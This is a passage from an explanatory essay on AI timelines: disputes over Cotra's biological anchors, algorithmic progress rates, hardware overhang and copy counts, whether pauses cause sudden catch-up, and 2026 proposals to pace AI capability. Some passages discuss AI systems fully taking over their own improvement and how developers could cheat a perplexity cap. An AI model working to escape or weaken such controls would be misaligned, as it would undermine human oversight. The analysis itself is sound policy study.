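Newer forecasts have dropped the comparison with biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimate of the compute required on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The group forecasts a narrower milestone, the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from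 late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The dispute over the method

Alexander defends most of the model and blames its late date on the growth rates. He also thinks the odd anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same median as all six combined.

Critics replied that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra had no sound way to do it. Averaging reduces random errors in estimates of the right quantity, but it doesn't help if the estimates are unrelated to it. In their view, an anchor that consists mostly of computation by worms should have cast doubt on the reasoning behind the others. They also pointed out that people could get 2030 instead of 2050 by putting their own guesses into the same spreadsheet.

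The argument that extremes cancel out supports the median date, but not the probabilities of earlier and later dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had noticed that Cotra used fixed growth rates, with no uncertainty ranges. In the table above, changing only the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by 13 years. Using ranges for the growth rates would have made early dates more probable, even if the median had stayed at 2050.

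Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether reasoning models are the kind of new method that Yudkowsky expected to upset the calculation. Alexander thinks they are too small a change. His critics think they explain much of the recent progress, since GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about 100 times as much as the one before. The estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute supports Alexander on the size of the error, because growth of 10.7-fold a year would produce the same increase in about a year. Reasoning would matter more if it kept producing gains of that size.

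Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case for the model before any of these results were in, in his Cold Takes essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and researchers may find a cheaper way sooner, so the date when such training becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. On that reading, 2050 is still a reasonable limit but a poor central estimate.

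In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a problem that David Schneider-Joseph had found with the model's starting point. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She relied on comparisons such as those between dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

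A constant efficiency gap conflicts with the rest of the model, in which algorithms improve every year. Over 20 years, they would improve about a hundredfold at Cotra's rate and more than a billionfold at the measured rate. The same gap can therefore be right in at most one of those years, and the comparisons give no reason to think that year was 2020. The anchors use a tenfold gap in running compute, and an error in that gap produces a larger error in training compute. By Cotra's formula, a model ten times as large takes about 60 times as much compute to train, because it also needs more examples.

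### Whether software and hardware can be forecast separately

Cotra and Davidson both treated better algorithms as a multiplier on physical compute. This works if an algorithm saves the same percentage of compute in small and large training runs, but Alexander's explanation for the low estimate suggests that the savings differ. He says that progress was slower on AlexNet's task because it had become easy, and faster at the frontier, where tasks are hard. If so, a forecaster can't measure the rate of progress on one task and apply it to another.

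The measured threefold rate is also hard to combine with Cotra's requirement. Epoch AI's main estimate covers models published from 2012 onwards, so it includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Cotra based her requirement on 2020 methods, which already included the transformer, so applying the full rate to her requirement may count part of the transformer's gain twice.

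Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9-fold a year begins in 2019, so it fits her baseline better, though it comes from small models. Using it instead of threefold lowers the growth in effective compute from about 10.8-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The medium-horizon date then moves from 2033 to 2034, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

Crox mentions scale-dependent gains too, noting that they could make the measured rate too low for the largest models. Tuning improvements that do not carry over from one model to the next would make the measured rate too high.

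Treating algorithmic progress as separate from growth in physical compute causes a much larger error if that growth slows. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the threefold algorithmic gain, on a logarithmic scale, appears only because training runs are getting larger. The table shows how long it would take to gain the remaining factor of 20,000 on the medium-horizon anchor.

| Growth in physical compute | Algorithmic gains independent of scale | Half of the gains dependent on scale |
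|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 7 years | 9 years |
| None | 9 years | 18 years |

Both assumptions give the same date as long as compute keeps growing at its recent pace, so no one can yet tell from the record which is right. Crox expects that pace to last only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to keep it up. Crox's scenarios therefore slow algorithmic progress along with compute, at half the rate.

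## Hardware overhang: sudden arrival and pauses

The original hardware overhang argument is that if researchers learn how to build human-level AI only after the hardware for it has become cheap, there may be enough hardware to run a great many copies at once. A newer argument with the same name is that if governments or companies stop training larger models for a few years while chips keep improving, progress could jump when training resumes.

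The shared name causes confusion. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that researchers were using several definitions. When the author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author found this definition useless because, with good enough methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware.

### Late software and many copies

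In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) began with forecasts like Moravec's, in which cheap hardware leads to human-level AI within a few decades. Critics usually reply that having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes the argument that what follows the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the limit. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever writes the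 program can then run many copies of it, or run it much faster, and use it to improve AI.

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue for a transition that is both late and gradual. If the software arrives soon, change should follow the pace of hardware, but if it arrives late, change should be sudden and come with little warning. He saw some evidence that software was the limit, because a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not made programs nearly that much more intelligent. Some research also has to happen in sequence, and he doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 people working for ten.

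Others soon repeated the idea. A speaker quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than necessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one reason AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it. AI Impacts published its definition of the term in 2018.

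### How many copies the training hardware could run

Sandberg assumed that a project limited by hardware would have little hardware to spare. That may be true of a handwritten program, but training a model takes far more compute than running it.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 150 billion tokens a day. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating text takes 2. At equal efficiency, the same hardware could generate three times as many tokens, or 450 billion a day. A copy of the model that writes 10 tokens a second, about twice the speed of speech, produces 864,000 tokens a day, so the hardware could run about 520,000 copies at once.

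The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

If GPT-3 had also trained for 100 days on its 300 billion tokens, its training hardware could have run only about 10,000 copies. That number grows with larger training runs. Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 times as much training compute goes with a model ten times as large and ten times as much text, so the hardware for a run of the same length could run ten times as many copies. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also argues that the gap between the hardware needed to train a model and to run it is growing, and guesses that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs to train but only about eight to run.

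Generating text is less efficient than training. During training the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every step.

A chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for many copies of a model. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so if each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip has to serve about 300 copies at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Each copy also stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and written so far, which limits how many fit in memory. If generation were a tenth as efficient as training, the hardware in the example would run about 50,000 copies. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before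 it answers, so each copy would get less done than its writing speed suggests.

Even 50,000 copies would be a large workforce, and the developer would have it without any software lag, as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky point out in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If compute limits building AI systems rather than running them, then once training ends, the same hardware can run large numbers of them. Sandberg's gradual, hardware-limited transition is therefore much less likely with AI systems that learn by training.

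The copies would still compete with experiments for the same chips. If AI research needs many large experiments, a laboratory that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

### What happened when software was late

The domain histories contain many examples of software lagging behind hardware. An ordinary PC was probably fast enough for champion-level chess about 13 years before a PC program played at that level. At the 1990s rate, compute per dollar grows roughly 1,800-fold in 13 years. This might seem to imply that someone in 2006 could suddenly have run 1,800 chess champions for the price of one.

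An AI landmark can't be reached with little compute until someone writes a program efficient enough to do it, and the first program to reach a landmark is usually wasteful. Deep Blue and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol both used a large amount of hardware. Programmers took more than a year in Go, and longer in chess, to do the same with much less.

Poker fits the original argument better. Judging by the resources they had used for their earlier program, Pluribus's developers had enough to compute its basic strategy about 1,200 times as soon as they had the method.

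The histories therefore suggest that hardware can have a lot of unused capability, but in chess and Go programmers took years to exploit it. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes treating this as a separate kind of overhang, the gap between what the first human-level AI achieves with its compute and what a better design could achieve with the same amount. That gap may close much faster for language models than it did in chess. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a budget that runs 50,000 copies at first would run 650,000 a year later. AI systems that can do AI research might make the cost fall even faster.

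### The case for racing, and the replies

The argument about pauses, by contrast, assumes that developers know how to use more compute but a rule stops them. As hardware accumulates, the gap between the models they have and the models they could train widens, and they close it quickly when the rule ends. That would leave little time for safety researchers to study each new level of capability or for society to adapt.

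Some people have concluded that it is safer to build powerful AI early, while compute is scarce. The best-known statement of this view is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. According to an excerpt in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it was safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, and that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". He also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models.

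*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that the overhang is plausibly small now compared with later, when new chip technology or a flood of investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute. A moratorium on large training runs would add to the overhang directly. The paper also argues that time is more valuable once powerful systems exist, so giving up a year now to gain a year then is worthwhile.

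Soares and Yudkowsky call the case for racing "a pretty bad argument". One of their objections is that using most of the world's compute doesn't guarantee gradual change. An AI system that needed that much might be smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips, after which the same resources could run thousands of faster systems. They think there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses as much as a large light bulb.

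They also argue that intelligence may have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual from a human point of view, but too quick for other animals to adapt to. Finally, they think building powerful AI sooner does nothing to solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers intend.

Soares and Yudkowsky add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which was hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the overhang small. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Their point about training hardware is a stronger objection to it, because it means racing would leave a large overhang of copies even if it prevented an overhang of idle chips.

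Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risk of an AI catastrophe against the lives that advanced medicine could save, counting only people alive today. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and only then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause at that point would directly address the overhang of copies, because it would delay the use of a finished model rather than its training.

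### How large a jump a pause could cause

A pause creates an overhang only if the inputs to AI keep growing during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) argues that most of these inputs would grow more slowly. Chip makers would invest less if their largest customers stopped needing more chips for training. Companies would spend less on research and on the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to catch up as they would have needed without a pause. The pause would leave safety researchers with less time overall only if developers caught up within months.

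A commenter disagreed and estimated how much larger the biggest training run could be after three years. The next table compares that estimate with annual growth rates from other sources in this history: 1.3-fold for compute per dollar, threefold for algorithms and 2.5-fold for spending.

| Input | Commenter's estimate | At the other rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 64-fold | 2.2-fold |
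| Better algorithms | 64-fold | 27-fold |
| Higher spending | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| Total | About 32,000-fold | About 900-fold |

The commenter's total is too high. Without a pause, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would grow about 1,200-fold in three years, so a 32,000-fold jump would take developers far beyond the level they would have reached anyway. The main error, in the first row, is assuming three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as fast as the last. Nvidia has released a new generation only about every two years.

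The second column also shows how much the jump depends on what the pause covers. If spending and algorithm research both stopped, cheaper chips alone would allow a 2.2-fold jump after three years, or about four months' progress at the recent pace. If only the largest training runs stopped and everything else continued, almost the full 900-fold increase could be available to developers when the pause ended.

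Real pauses would probably fall in between. Commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* pointed out that the most likely kind of pause is a limit on the largest training runs, and that companies would still buy chips to run existing models. That demand could last for years. Tom Reed, summarizing an interview on how to slow AI development, describes a large "product overhang", meaning that people have yet to find most uses for existing models. He gives this as a reason to expect economic growth to continue during a pause, but it also implies that companies would keep building data centres, which they could later use for training.

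Some hardware would still take years to build after a pause. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for more compute, based on how much it wants to invest.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
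| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait for new hardware. If chip makers and data centre builders had cut back during a pause, developers could use existing hardware at once but would have to wait for more. The wait can be shorter when a company hurries. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips in 122 days.

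### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to sudden catch-up growth, other technologies should provide examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. He found no clear case in which something outside the technology stopped progress, an important input kept improving during the pause, and progress then returned quickly to its old trend.

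The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

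Optical cables match the expected pattern better, with steady growth, a pause, and rapid growth back to the trend. But the pause occurred because the next generation of cable needed three major design changes at once, while earlier generations had usually needed one. Heninger therefore did not count the pause as evidence about bans. He also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, but could not find comparable data on production costs from before and after the ban.

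Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban can also drive away investors and talented people, and the investors may return sooner. An input may also improve more slowly if its main customer stops buying it. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI companies are major buyers of GPUs and the only buyers of TPUs.

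In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the forum version of the article, a reader proposed the US Navy as an example. Treaties limited warship building from 1922 to 1936, and the navy's total tonnage then rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found a similar pattern in the data for the US, and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history writer then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with figures sometimes off by a factor of ten. The war alone is also enough to explain the growth, because countries build warships when they expect to fight.

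Heninger's search of several hundred graphs makes a full return to trend look unlikely. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, though, because only graphs that include a pause with an outside cause test the argument, and he doesn't say how many do. In the one good case, progress did speed up after the pause.

Another commenter, on AI Impacts' blog, objected that AI may be a special case. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which a ban would stop, but AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause on the most advanced AI. This effect is real but small, since falling prices account for only a 2.2-fold increase over three years in the table above. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which depends on how much investors expect to earn from AI.

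### Whether developers could use the extra hardware at once

Having the hardware doesn't guarantee that developers can use it well. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, developers immediately reach the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He expects the outcome to fall between the two. For instance, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

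Several of the domain histories fit the second model. Much more computing power improved the logic solver Grasp, the chess program Rebel and AlphaGo fairly little, and programmers had to change the method before the hardware could help much more.

Training language models is different because the same method keeps giving better results as training runs grow, and some algorithmic gains grow too. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by 3.6, without any new idea. A pause in large training runs would therefore delay some algorithmic gains while hardware accumulated, and both would be available when the runs resumed.

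Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of the same size in 2018. Measured rates of algorithmic progress allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If methods improved 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold a year, those available in 2018 were 4 to 8 times less efficient than those used for GPT-3 in 2020. A run of GPT-4's size in 2018 would then have matched a version of GPT-3 trained with roughly 9 to 19 times its actual compute. That would have been far better than anything else in 2018, but well short of GPT-4. This estimate assumes that such a large run would have worked the first time.

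OpenAI may recently have had a small overhang of this kind. If the forum user gw is right that a backlog in pretraining caused the 2026 acceleration, developers can catch up within months when they have kept improving their methods and buying chips. The delay had technical causes, though, so Heninger would not count it. It also affected only one part of training, while OpenAI kept improving its models through reinforcement learning.

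### Unused money, and the shortage of 2026

An overhang can also consist of money that nobody has decided to spend. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) made this claim two months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Training the model had cost about $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. These companies could therefore easily afford a project a hundred times as large. Cheaper chips could add another factor of ten, so Jones thought a 100- to 1,000-fold increase was possible in the very near term, and worried that companies would start such projects within months.

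Jones also listed what might prevent this. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several projects a hundred times as large could have used up the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips was an unsolved problem. One commenter thought the main obstacle was that Google and DeepMind did not share OpenAI's confidence that larger models would keep getting better.

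Jones was roughly right about the size of the increase but wrong about its speed. GPT-4, with 67 times GPT-3's compute, came out in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. That is about 4.4-fold a year, which is fast but close to the usual growth in training compute. Epoch AI argues that a sudden jump is unlikely when nobody knows what a larger model will earn. Investors prefer to increase spending about tenfold at a time and look at the results before going further, because a thousandfold increase in one step would be ruinous if they were wrong.

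There was also an overhang in hardware. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, notes that factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could adapt the designs for AI and shift production from other chips. Huge amounts of digital text were already available, and most office work had moved to computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

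By May 2026, when Newman was writing, the overhang had turned into a shortage. When one company could not use some of its capacity, another soon took it over, as Anthropic did with one of xAI's giant data centres. Developers had used up the spare capacity over several years instead of all at once.

The number of capable AI systems could increase suddenly even during a chip shortage, when few chips are idle. A company can replace an old model with a new one on the chips that already serve its customers, and the more hardware the old model was using, the more copies of the new one can start immediately. A shortage also makes chip production more likely to continue during a pause in training, because manufacturers would have unfilled orders from companies that only want to run existing models.

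### Agreed limits on capability

In late 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies proposed ways to slow AI development in steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Dario Amodei also published proposals for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

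Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which rises and falls with a model's loss. Developers would commit not to go below a given perplexity until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who considers this a better basis than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

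Under a cap on training compute, developers can keep making better models as their algorithms improve, so less progress builds up behind the cap. A limit on perplexity holds them at the same level however good their algorithms are, so both hardware and better methods can accumulate. When that limit is relaxed, a developer may be able to reach the new level immediately but can't go past it, so relaxing it in small steps would prevent the large leap that worries opponents of a pause. Stein-Perlman had similarly recommended a ceiling that rises gradually over one that expires all at once.

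The size of the overhang depends largely on whether the limit holds capability down. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so developers could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning without crossing a limit based on pretraining loss. This would leave a smaller overhang but also weaken the limit.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of this limit, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing down, and worry that developers could cheat. For example, a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

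Limiting hardware would address the overhang more directly. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe Plan A, a scenario in which governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts. Countries trade permits for compute, and the permits limit its growth to one doubling a year. If they covered all large data centres, little unused hardware could build up during the pause. But the AI copies already running would remain, and they would be at least as capable as the best human researchers.
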